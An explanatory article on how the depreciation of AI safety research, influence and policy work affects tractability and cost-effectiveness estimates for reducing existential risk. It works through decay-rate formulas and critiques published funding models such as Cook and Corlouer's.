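# Depreciation of AI safety work in tractability and cost-effectiveness estimates

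## What cost-effectiveness estimates measure and where depreciation enters

AI safety is the research, testing and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns particular systems, companies and laws, which change, so work that is useful when it is finished can be nearly useless five years later. Economists call an asset's loss of value over time depreciation, and the term also applies to safety work. Depreciation matters most to people who decide where money should go, because they compare causes by estimating how much good an extra dollar does. Other things equal, a dollar does less good if the work it funds loses its value sooner.

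For AI safety, the good being measured is usually a reduction in existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or permanently destroy most of its potential. The definition therefore includes risks other than extinction, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

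Single projects change the probability of such a catastrophe very little, so analysts measure the change in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A project that lowers the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.99% reduces it by one basis point. Dividing the reduction by the project's cost gives basis points per billion dollars. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used this unit in a 2023 model of hypothetical $100 million projects. Other writers use the inverse, dollars per basis point.

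A funder needs to know the marginal effect, meaning the effect of the next dollar, rather than the average effect of all the dollars so far or the total value of preventing a catastrophe. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) uses headphones to show why total value doesn't determine how much to pay. A good pair might be worth $6,000 or more to someone in health and productivity, but that person should not pay $6,000 when excellent ones cost under $500. Similarly, human survival is enormously valuable, but how much a funder should pay to reduce existential risk by a basis point depends on the cheapest way available to do it.

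### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone can estimate good per dollar directly for a problem like AI risk, so people split it into parts. The best-known split comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours set out a quantitative form of it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Importance is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one extra dollar represents, which is large in a small field and tiny in a big one. (80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability.) Written as fractions, the three multiply:

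(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The middle quantities cancel, as an example with invented numbers shows. Solving a problem would remove 300 basis points of risk, the field spends $300 million a year, and doubling that spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $3 million is a 1% increase. If returns are proportional over such a small increase, it solves 0.01% of the problem and removes 0.03 basis points of risk, or 10 basis points per billion dollars.

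*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the formula, criticizes the cancelling. It objects that the three factors only restate good done per dollar, so the intermediate values are irrelevant, and that tractability is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, since any spending is an infinite percentage increase. The second objection rarely matters in practice, because almost every problem has somebody working on it. The first is algebraically correct, and it means that an analyst can include depreciation in any one of the three factors and get the same answer. An analyst can also count the loss twice by accident or leave it out entirely, and neither mistake is visible in the formula.

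### What depreciation is, and what it is not

Suppose a team builds a safety test for this year's AI model from two hundred prompts in which a user asks outright for help with something dangerous. The model complies with forty of them, and the developer fixes the fault. Next year's model refuses all two hundred, whether or not it would comply with a subtler request. Passing no longer distinguishes a safe model from an unsafe one, so the test has lost most of its value.

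The test's prompts have not changed. *Assigning Economic Value to Natural Resources* (1994), a volume on environmental accounting, distinguishes physical depreciation, a decline in an asset's physical ability to generate useful services, from economic depreciation, a decline in its ability to provide services of value. Safety research depreciates almost entirely in the economic sense.

The depreciation rate, δ, is the yearly proportional rate at which past work loses its power to reduce risk. The decay factor is the share of the work's original value that remains at the critical period, when the catastrophe would occur or be averted. If the hypothetical project above keeps 30% of its value until then, its decay factor is 0.3 and its cost-effectiveness falls from 10 basis points per billion dollars to 3.

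Depreciation differs from a pure time discount, which is a moral judgement that welfare counts for less the later it occurs. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when someone lives it. A reader who agrees can still believe that a test written in 2026 will be worthless in 2035 because it will do nothing to protect welfare by then.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) discusses the worry that the expected effects of present actions fade so quickly that near-term consequences dominate. It responds by pointing to persistent states, conditions in which the world tends to stay for a very long time once it enters them. Human extinction is one and, the paper argues, human survival is another. An action that makes the better state more likely therefore has effects that do not fade. This is a strong reply for the years after the critical period, but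 it assumes that the action changes the odds of reaching the better state. Through depreciation, a safety technique waiting to be used loses its ability to change those odds.

Diminishing returns differ from depreciation because they depend on how much people have spent rather than on how much time has passed. Cotton-Barratt argued in *Areas of endeavour* that when a field has many different problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, each doubling of total resources tends to produce about the same benefit. Under that law, an extra dollar does a fifth as much good once the field has absorbed 1,000 units of resources as it did at 200. If everyone stopped work for ten years, the law implies that the next dollar would do as much good as before, whereas depreciation would reduce the value of past work during those years.

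Cost-effectiveness also depends on the chance that the work succeeds at all. 80,000 Hours includes this chance in tractability, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain solution to a tenth of it. Duffy treats it separately, with scenarios in which a project has either a 20% or a 90% chance of having any effect on existential risk. Depreciation then applies only to work that succeeded. For example, a hypothetical project with a 20% chance of working and a decay factor of 0.5 has a tenth of the value of one that is certain to work and lasts. But if whoever estimated the 20% meant "a 20% chance that this helps when the time comes", the figure already includes the decay, and halving it would count the decay twice.

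### Four ways in which the value goes

The most obvious cause of depreciation is that AI systems change. A technique for reading the internals of one kind of model, or for correcting a fault that one training method produces, may not carry over to the next model or method. The loss can be sudden, with a fix holding its value for two years and then losing nearly all of it in the month when developers adopt a new method.

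Tests and defences can also lose value through use. Once an evaluation's questions circulate widely, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and people can then learn little from a good score. Attackers who study a filter learn to get round it. A test that its owners keep secret and seldom run might last a long time, unlike a fix that has gone out of date, but people would learn less from it in the meantime.

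Rules and organisations depreciate in a third way, when a government reverses or neglects them. A legislature can quickly repeal a reporting requirement. It can also keep the requirement but cut the staff who read the reports, which is harder to see from outside and may have the same effect.

Replacement differs from other forms of depreciation because the work keeps functioning. If a charity pays for a monitoring tool in 2026 that a large company would have built in 2028 anyway, the grant bought two extra years of having the tool. After 2028, the world is as safe as it would have been without the grant. The tool may still be in daily use in 2035, but none of its benefit that year is attributable to the 2026 grant.

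Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is an early attempt to consider several of these losses together. Ord called the general difficulty nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see its form and the best ways to work on it. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach to the right one, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy.

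That tenth is Ord's judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it. It also combines effects that an estimate has to count separately. Research on the wrong risk never had the estimated value, so it should be counted in the chance of failure. Research that others would have done anyway counts as replacement. Only part of the discount reflects once-useful work becoming less effective, and Ord does not say how large that part is. He also leaves out the used-up test and the reversed rule, perhaps because there were few AI safety tests and hardly any rules in 2014.

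### Where the rate sits in an estimate

An analyst who wants to allow for all this has a choice of places to do it.

One place depreciation can enter an estimate is the tractability term. If doubling the field's resources would solve 1% of the problem today, but only half of that work would still function at the critical period, the analyst can write 0.5% and leave the other terms unchanged. This is simple, but readers who see only the final number can't tell that it was adjusted.

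Depreciation also enters through the duration of the effect. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume in their pandemic estimate that spending on health systems lowers the risk throughout the next hundred years and not afterwards. Duffy's model applies each reduction to the cumulative risk over 120 to 180 years. She lists this as a limitation, since the timing and persistence of risk reductions probably matter too, and names both as things to add. Including persistence would make a large difference for a fix that works on three generations of AI models.

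Duration also affects costs. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay that values risk reduction by its benefit to people already alive, assumes a 1% extinction risk over the century and a project that costs $1 billion every year and cuts that risk by a hundredth, or one basis point. Over the whole century, the project costs $100 billion per basis point. Mistaking the $1 billion for a single payment would make the project look a hundred times more cost-effective. Paying every year is one way to deal with depreciation, since later payments can replace work that has expired. But the total cost then already includes this upkeep, and applying a decay factor as well would count it twice.

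The least obvious place where depreciation enters is the count of resources already in the field. 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by current annual spending, which is a flow, whereas Cotton-Barratt's law concerns the stock of total resources invested. If some of the work has expired, that stock is smaller than the total spent on it. Economists face the same problem when they measure capital. Martin, Nakamura and Soloveichik (2024) give three ways to value an asset: its market purchase price, cumulated past investment less depreciation, and the discounted value of its future benefits. The three agree only under restrictive conditions. Nobody trades AI safety research on a market, and its future benefits are in dispute, so it has to be valued by past investment less depreciation.

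Accounting for depreciation can change an estimate substantially. Suppose a field has spent $100 million in each of the past ten years. Without depreciation, its stock of work is $1 billion. If half of the surviving work expires each year, the stock is only about $200 million, nearly all of it recent. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar then does five times as much good as it would if the stock were $1 billion. But the work it funds will expire at the same rate, so the gain is partly illusory unless the critical period is near. Depreciation can therefore raise or lower an estimate, because it shrinks the existing stock, which makes new work more valuable, but also shortens the life of that new work.

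### Why a tractability figure seldom settles the question

Part of the reason is that the definition does not specify how long the extra effort lasts. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling direct effort, measured in dollars per year, which could mean doubling it for one year or indefinitely. There is a similar gap when it converts scores back into impact. At a total score of 28, one extra person saves a million years of healthy life per year, or reduces existential risk by 0.001%, but no period is given for the risk reduction. 80,000 Hours also notes that some problems will attract far more effort in future than others, and that it has no general way to account for this. Future effort drives replacement, one of the four causes of loss, so replacement has no fixed place in the framework.

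The numbers are also mostly judgements. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates for AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying the two gives a risk reduction of at least 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point, per billion dollars. They do not say how long the work stays useful. Read literally, the 1% already accounts for decay and replacement, because it includes only catastrophes that the spending averts and that would otherwise occur, so it needs no further correction. But if someone arrived at 1% by picturing today's research applied to today's systems, the decay factor would still have to be applied.

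NunoSempere's benchmark for technical AI safety research has the same ambiguity in a different place. It compares the risk that the whole AI safety community has removed so far, which NunoSempere puts at between 0.01% and 2%, with the community's cost, calculated as the number of people times their yearly cost times the average length of their careers to date. The cost needs no depreciation because the money has already been spent. Any allowance for work that has expired, or will expire before the critical period, has to be included in the guess about risk removed, and that range is wide enough to be consistent with almost any decay rate.

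## How a decay rate changes the value of a dollar

A decay factor depends on how fast work loses value and on when the critical period comes. Nobody has measured either for AI safety as a whole, so the calculations below are illustrations that use simple assumptions and guessed or invented rates.

### Known and uncertain dates

Suppose the critical period comes T years after a team finishes its work. If the work loses value at a constant rate δ, then in a short time dt it loses a fraction δ × dt of its remaining value. Compounding these losses gives a decay factor of e^(−δT). At δ = 0.25, 78% of the value remains after one year, 29% after five and 0.7% after twenty.

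The same formula covers a fix that stops working all at once. If the risk of that happening is a constant δ per year, e^(−δT) is the probability that the fix still works at time T. A funder with many such fixes can expect about that share of them to survive, provided they fail independently. If a single change in how developers train models would disable them all, the expected share is the same, but either all of them survive or none do.

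In reality the date is uncertain. Suppose that the critical period has a constant chance λ per year of arriving, if it has not arrived already. The mean wait is then 1/λ years, so λ = 0.2 means a mean wait of five years. The probability density of arrival at time t is λe^(−λt), and the work still has a share e^(−δt) of its value at that time. Multiplying the two and adding up over all future dates gives the expected decay factor:

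∫ λe^(−λt) × e^(−δt) dt = λ/(λ + δ)

If the critical period arrives at rate λ and the work expires at rate δ, the chance that the critical period arrives before the work expires is λ/(λ + δ), λ's share of the combined rate.

| Depreciation rate δ | Half-life | Known date, 5 years away | Uncertain date, mean wait 5 years | Known date, 20 years away | Uncertain date, mean wait 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
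| 0.03 | 23 years | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 years | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 0.69 | 1 year | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |

The rates 0.03 for safety research and 0.25 for influence over AI developers are guesses from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how fast funders should spend to prepare for artificial general intelligence. The rate of 0.69 is invented to represent work that loses half its value every year. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* estimated R&D depreciation rates for major US high-tech industries from 1987 to 2007 and found them generally higher than the 15% a year that economists traditionally assume. But those estimates come from a model of profits, and a company's profit can fall because competitors catch up, even if its technology still works as well as before.

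Depreciation matters less when the wait is short. If the date of the critical period is known, the loss depends only on the product δT, so one year at a rate of 0.25 reduces value about as much as eight years at 0.03. The wait may be very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If the critical period were one year away, the decay factors would be 0.97, 0.78 and 0.50. Even work with a half-life of one year would lose only half its value, a smaller difference than that between Duffy's 20% and 90% chances that a project has any effect at all. But the arrival of such a system isn't itself a catastrophe,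 and the critical period could come some years later.

### Why the mean wait is not enough

At δ = 0.69 and a mean wait of 20 years, the decay factor is nearly 70,000 times as large when the date of the critical period is uncertain as when it is known. This is because an uncertain date leaves a 14% chance that the critical period comes within three years, and those early arrivals account for 89% of the expected value.

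The answer therefore depends heavily on what happens in the first few years. Suppose the critical period cannot come in the next three years and the mean wait after that is 17 years, so the overall mean is still 20. The decay factor falls from 0.07 to 0.01 for δ = 0.69, but only from 0.63 to 0.61 for δ = 0.03. Someone funding short-lived work therefore needs to know the chance of an early catastrophe, and a forecast of the average wait is of little use to them.

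Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. From the end of 2026, the waits are 1, 9 and 19 years. At δ = 0.25, the decay factors are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.009. If each date were equally likely (the note doesn't give these odds), the expected factor would be 0.30, with 87% of it from the 2027 scenario. The factor for the mean wait, just under ten years, would be only 0.09.

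This assumes that the work would do equal good in every scenario if it did not decay, which is probably false because earlier AI arrival leaves less time for other people to work on the problem. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) defines the value of extra work on a scenario as the scenario's probability times the relevance of work done today, divided by the total relevance-weighted resources that the problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates for AI arriving within 20 years and in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates made the early scenario 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem's total resources ten times as large. Multiplied together, these make extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable. The probabilities are more than a decade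 old, but the argument about resources does not depend on them.

In the other direction, Forethought estimates that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, assuming that humanity avoided an AI takeover in both cases. At δ = 0.03, work done now retains 27% more of its value in 2027 than in 2035, so Forethought's adjustment makes the later scenario the better one to help with. At δ = 0.25, the work retains seven times as much value in 2027, and the adjustment changes little.

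Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring depreciation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In one version of the model, safety knowledge loses value as capability advances, so that a share e^(−dΔF) survives a capability gain of ΔF. Suppose half survives the whole period. The equivalent yearly rate is 0.46 if the period takes 18 months, as in Gan's full-speed scenario, and 0.28 if developers stretch it to 30 months. Safety knowledge does not depreciate during a complete pause in capability research. This model seems closer to how technical fixes expire than a constant yearly rate does, and it implies that a rate observed during slow progress will be too low once progress speeds up.

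### Risk that continues every year

Some catastrophes have no single critical period. A person could use AI to help make a weapon this year, next year or in any year after that. Suppose some work lowers the yearly risk by r when it is new, and this reduction fades at rate δ. The total reduction is

∫ re^(−δt) dt = r/δ

Since the half-life is 0.693/δ, the total is 1.44 times r times the half-life, so doubling the half-life doubles the total. With r = 1 basis point per year, the work removes a total of 33 basis points at δ = 0.03, 4 at δ = 0.25 and 1.4 at δ = 0.69.

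(Adding up the yearly reductions is an approximation. It works when the yearly risk is small, since a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once.)

How much the half-life matters also depends on how long the danger lasts. If it ends after ten years, the three totals are 8.6, 3.7 and 1.4 basis points, compared with 10 for work that never decays. Effort spent making work last longer than the danger is wasted. Over 120 years, the shortest horizon in Duffy's model, permanent work would remove 120 basis points and work with δ = 0.25 only 4, so an analyst who left out depreciation would overstate the value of the decaying work thirtyfold. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends an earlier model by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski and makes persistence a variable.

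Gan's model lies between the two cases, because the danger builds up over a limited period of AI development. Without extra safety work, the probability of catastrophe in the scenario is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start, with the compute for capability research moved to safety research, cuts it by 60.2 percentage points if all safety knowledge carries over to later models. If only half survives the period, the cut is 44.4 points. Halving the surviving knowledge therefore reduces the benefit by about a quarter. One reason is that the knowledge also protects against dangers early in the period, before it has lost much value. The other is that each halving of the danger removes less of it than the one before. These percentages come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2027 forecast, and not from data.

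Postponing research that expires keeps it fresh for when people need it, but leaves them unprotected against earlier dangers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), makes the general point that knowledge acquired early protects against more of the remaining danger. In the pause scenario, losing half the knowledge moves the best starting date by only 2.1 months, which gains 0.03 percentage points. Waiting helps more if safety research also becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8.

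### Why an average rate misleads

A funder's portfolio usually contains both lasting and short-lived work. Suppose half of its value decays at 0.7 a year and half at 0.03. After ten years, almost none of the first half and 74% of the second remain, or about 37% of the total. Applying the average rate of 0.365 to the whole portfolio would give under 3%.

Estimates of a portfolio's remaining value should average the share of each part that survives, not the decay rates. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed this for interest rates. If nobody knows which of several rates will apply to the distant future, the discount factors should be averaged, and the combined rate then declines over time towards the lowest of the possible rates. The portfolio's decay rate falls in the same way. At first the portfolio loses value at 0.365 a year,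 but by the tenth year nearly everything with a short life has gone and the rest is decaying at about 0.03 a year.

Averaging the half-lives, which are about 1 and 23 years, doesn't solve the problem. Their average of 12 years would imply that 56% remains after ten years, which is too high. The average decay rate is fairly accurate over a single year, implying that 69% remains when the true figure is 73%, so its error matters mainly for long waits.

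For a wait of ten years, it also matters which half of the portfolio an analyst studies. If the short-lived work decayed at 0.35 rather than 0.7, the share remaining would rise only from 37% to 39%. If the durable work decayed at 0.06 rather than 0.03, the share would fall from 37% to 27%. Estimating how much of the work is durable, and how durable it is, is therefore much more useful than estimating whether a quick fix lasts one year or two.

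Uncertainty about a single rate works the same way mathematically. If a technique is equally likely to decay at 0.7 or at 0.03, its expected decay factor after ten years is also 0.37, even though the technique will actually keep either most of its value or almost none.

An analyst who cannot name two possible rates may want to spread the probability more smoothly. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, does this with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. For the simplest member of the family, the exponential distribution, the expected factor after a delay T is 1/(1 + δT), where δ is now the mean rate. Sozou derived this hyperbolic form in 1998, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains. For a mean rate of 0.25 and a known wait of 20 years, the factor is 0.17,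 compared with 0.007 for a fixed rate of 0.25.

That 0.17 also appears in the table, for a known rate of 0.25 and an uncertain date with a mean wait of 20 years. The values match because λ is 1 divided by the mean wait T, so λ/(λ + δ) equals 1/(1 + δT). Being unsure about the rate in this way has exactly the same effect as being unsure about the date.

### How a smaller stock offsets a shorter life

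The analysis so far assumes that the value of undecayed work is fixed. But depreciation also shrinks the existing stock of work, which makes new work more valuable. Under some assumptions, this increase fully offsets the loss from decay.

Suppose a field spends a constant amount I each year. Its stock of useful work gains I and loses a fraction δ each year, so it settles at I/δ, where the gain equals the loss. With spending of $100 million a year, the stock is about $3.3 billion at δ = 0.03, $400 million at δ = 0.25 and $145 million at δ = 0.69.

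Now suppose that the yearly benefit is logarithmic, equal to v times the natural logarithm of the stock, where v sets the scale of the benefit. One more dollar of stock is then worth v divided by the stock, or vδ/I, in its first year. After that its benefit fades at rate δ, and the analyst may also discount it at a rate ρ, for example because some other catastrophe might make the work irrelevant. Adding up over time gives the value of a marginal dollar:

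(vδ/I) × 1/(δ + ρ) = vδ/(I(δ + ρ))

If ρ is zero, δ cancels and the dollar is worth v/I. A dollar at δ = 0.69 does 23 times as much good per year as one at δ = 0.03, but the good lasts only 1/23 as long.

With a positive discount rate, an extra dollar is worth more when work decays quickly, because its benefits come sooner. At ρ = 0.02, its value is 0.60v/I for δ = 0.03 and 0.97v/I for δ = 0.69. Faster decay still leaves the field worse off. The field provides 3.1v less benefit every year at δ = 0.69 than at δ = 0.03, although an extra dollar does at least as much to improve it.

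For a single critical period, the result depends on whether its date is known. Here v is the benefit at that moment. If the date is uncertain, a dollar is worth (vδ/I) × λ/(λ + δ), which increases with δ, and λ acts as a discount rate. If the date is known, the dollar is worth (vδ/I) × e^(−δT), and over a long wait the decay of the work it funds outweighs the advantage of adding to a smaller stock. For a critical period exactly 20 years away, a dollar spent today is worth about ten times as much at δ = 0.03 as at δ = 0.25. At the higher rate, almost nothing from today's dollar will remain in the stock by then, and most of the stock will be recent work.

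### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation is exact only if returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt warns that the 2015 models rely on this assumption and that other rates of diminishing returns could change their conclusions substantially. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* describes a hypothetical field with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which people divide their effort equally among the unsolved ones. The next unit of work does four times as much good after 200 units of resources as after 1,000, whereas with logarithmic returns it would do five times as much. If those resources stand for the stock of useful work, a fivefold increase in δ that shrinks the stock from 1,000 units to 200 leaves a dollar with four-fifths of its value. The next unit does only 1.4 times as much good after 1,000 units as after 2,000, instead of twice as much. Doubling δ when the stock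 is 2,000 would reduce a dollar's value by 30%, because the dollar would do 1.4 times as much good per year for half as long.

Thresholds disrupt the cancellation more severely. Suppose that safety work has no effect until the stock reaches $1 billion and its full effect from then on. With spending of $100 million a year, the field stays below the threshold at both δ = 0.25 and δ = 0.69, so a small extra grant achieves nothing in either case. Scarcity doesn't make work more valuable when there is too little of it to succeed. At δ = 0.03, the field eventually passes the threshold by a wide margin, and an extra dollar then achieves nothing because the stock is already large enough. A marginal dollar makes a difference only when δ is close to 0.10.

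Cook and Corlouer's model has a smoother version of this, in which the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. They varied the money available at the start from a thousandth of their estimate to ten times it. Successive tenfold increases raised the model's discounted probability of success by about 1, 5, 23 and 35 percentage points, whereas logarithmic returns would have made the four gains equal. The S-shape is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a problem where half a solution may not help much. If it is right, fast depreciation could keep a small field permanently on the flat early part of the curve.

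The other requirement is that the field has reached a steady state. At δ = 0.03 and with constant spending, the stock needs 77 years to reach 90% of its final level, and AI safety is much younger than that. If spending has always grown at the same rate and always will, the stock grows in step with it and δ still cancels when ρ is zero. The result fails when the growth rate changes. Cook and Corlouer guess that spending on safety research grew by 25% a year from 2005. If spending stayed level from today, a dollar would be worth 2.5v/I at δ = 0.03 but 1.2v/I at δ = 0.69, because durable work would keep helping during the decades when the field was still short of it. If growth accelerated instead, durable work would lose more value than short-lived work, because most of its life would fall in years when the field had far more work to draw on.

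## Models that already contain a decay rate

Three published models put numbers on how the value of risk-reducing work changes with time. Cook and Corlouer's spending model has one depreciation rate for research and another for influence. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, discounts research according to the year it is done. Rethink Priorities varies how many years a risk reduction lasts. The numbers are nearly all judgements, so it matters where they came from and how much the results would change if they were wrong.

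### Research and influence as separate stocks

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence or save. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models that the community controls. Influence is the community's degree of control over how developers build AGI, through personal contacts or through legislation. With depreciation written as a positive rate δ, the two stocks R and I change as follows:

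dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) − δ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) − δ_I × I

In this model, x is yearly spending, η sets how quickly returns to that spending diminish, and α sets whether a larger stock makes new work cheaper or more expensive. c(t) is the influence a given amount of spending buys, relative to 2015, and it falls as more groups compete for developers' attention.

| | Research: guess (90% interval) | Influence: guess (90% interval) |
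| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 (−1.5 to 1) | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) |
| Depreciation rate, δ | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.2) | 0.25 (0.15 to 3) |
| Implied half-life | 23 years (3.5 to 69 years) | 2.8 years (12 weeks to 4.6 years) |

(The published signs are inconsistent. The influence equation subtracts a rate that the appendix gives as −0.25, which would make influence grow by itself. The surrounding text clearly describes a loss.)

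Depreciation is much harder to make up for here than in the simple model of the previous section, where each dollar added the same amount to the stock. With constant spending, the research stock eventually settles at x_R^0.3 ÷ δ_R. If δ_R were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the stock would be half as large. Restoring it would take ten times the yearly spending, because with an exponent of 0.3 a tenfold increase only doubles the research produced. For influence, if the depreciation rate doubles, the funder has to spend 32 times as much to keep the same stock.

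The model combines the stocks of research (R) and influence (I) into a measure of preparedness, (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3), in which research can partly but not fully replace influence. The chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year is an S-shaped function of preparedness that year. Cook and Corlouer weight this chance by the probability of AGI arriving that year, apply a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes, and search for the spending schedule that gives the highest total. In 2022 they tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

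### Where the research rate came from

The only calculation behind the 3% is a thought experiment. Cook and Corlouer guess that if AGI does not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on current large language models will still be useful. A constant decay rate that leaves a share s after T years is −ln(s)/T, and they take T to be 38 years. For 1% this gives 0.12. For 30% they print 0.12 again, but the correct result is 0.03.

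The figure of 38 years also looks like a mistake. In 2022, when the estimate was written, 2050 was 28 years away, and the same appendix uses 78 years for the time to 2100. Over 28 years, the range is 0.04 to 0.16.

The rate they chose, 0.03, is therefore slightly below the corrected range. It would leave 43% of the research useful in 2050. The rate could still be reasonable, since the thought experiment covers only language-model research and the stock also contains people and more general knowledge. But those parts have no separate estimates, and the same rate applies to a paper on a particular language model and to the person who wrote it.

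For shorter timelines, the same guess leads to two very different conclusions, depending on what makes research go out of date. If the cause is the passage of time, the yearly rate stays at 0.04 to 0.16 and more research survives a shorter wait. If the cause is how much AI has to change before it becomes AGI, only 1% to 30% survives however quickly that change happens, so a shorter wait implies a higher yearly rate. The table shows the results for both cases.

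| Years until AGI | Share still useful, if the yearly rate is 0.04 to 0.16 | Yearly rate, if 1% to 30% is still useful at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 1% to 30% | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 10 | 19% to 65% | 0.12 to 0.46 |
| 5 | 44% to 81% | 0.24 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 72% to 92% | 0.60 to 2.3 |

Someone who expects AGI in five years could use this one guess to defend a decay factor anywhere from 0.01 to 0.81. The true factor is probably between the two columns. If AGI arrives in two years, its developers will probably have used methods close to today's, so more than 30% of current research could apply to it. But research would also go out of date faster each year than it would if progress were slow. The published interval's upper limit of 0.2 on the yearly rate seems too low for anyone with short timelines.

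Cook and Corlouer give no equivalent calculation for influence, but they give two reasons why it should depreciate: the developers the community influences may become less important, and the number of developers may grow. Neither reason leads to 0.25 in particular. The upper end of the interval is twenty times the lower end, and would leave only 5% of influence after a year.

According to the write-up, the parameter estimates are Cook's, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The published sensitivity tests vary the discount rate, the growth of funds, the starting money, diminishing returns and several other inputs, but they do not vary either depreciation rate on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the recommended spending depends on either rate.

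### When fast decay favours betting on short timelines

In one of the model's cases, the median date for AGI is 2050, yet the best schedule has the funder spend heavily straight away, in effect betting that AGI will arrive much sooner. Cook and Corlouer find that this can happen when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence quickly depreciates or becomes expensive.

The influence equation suggests why. To keep influence level, the funder must replace what expires each year, so x_I^0.2 × c has to stay constant. If competition halves c, spending must rise 32-fold. Cook guesses that c had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and will eventually reach 0.02. Offsetting that further fall would take 24 million times as much spending, which is impossible. Because influence expires, the funder can't buy it while it is cheap and keep it until 2050. The funder can therefore do little about influence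 in the late scenarios, and the money does more good in the early ones.

The figure of 24 million depends on the exponent of 0.2, which is also a guess. With an exponent of 0.5, the top of the published interval, the increase would be 900-fold. That is still far more than any funder could afford, so the general point holds if influence does become that expensive.

Fast decay can also be a reason to wait. The appendix contains a second model, in which a funder decides when to convert a growing stock of skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge into direct work, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems. The growing stock increases by 40% a year, slowing towards 20%. Direct work depreciates at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, so 61% of it is left after one year and 37% after two. The best schedule initially converts up to about 3% a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or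 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030.

Conversion then peaks after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that this makes sense while the community grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. With growth of 20% to 40% a year, the funder gains enough from waiting to keep postponing direct work. They also note that their timelines give AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years, and that a larger chance would raise early spending.

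### Criticism and later versions

Phil Trammell, an economist who has written about when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach broadly right for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes this a problem in game theory, and the answers may differ. Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable.

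His example concerns an optional feature called a fire alarm, a period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend quickly. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so a comparison between the two depends on the unit of money. A billion dollars produces 5.6 times as much research before the alarm as after it if the money is counted in millions (1,000^0.3 against 1,000^0.05), 178 times as much if it is counted in single dollars, and the same amount if it is counted in billions.

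Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error doesn't affect them. It does affect the finding that an alarm would raise the funder's prospects by 36% or 56%, depending on its length. In a later comment, Cook called the implementation "subtly problematic", credited Trammell with the point, and said he had not computed the results with a corrected approach.

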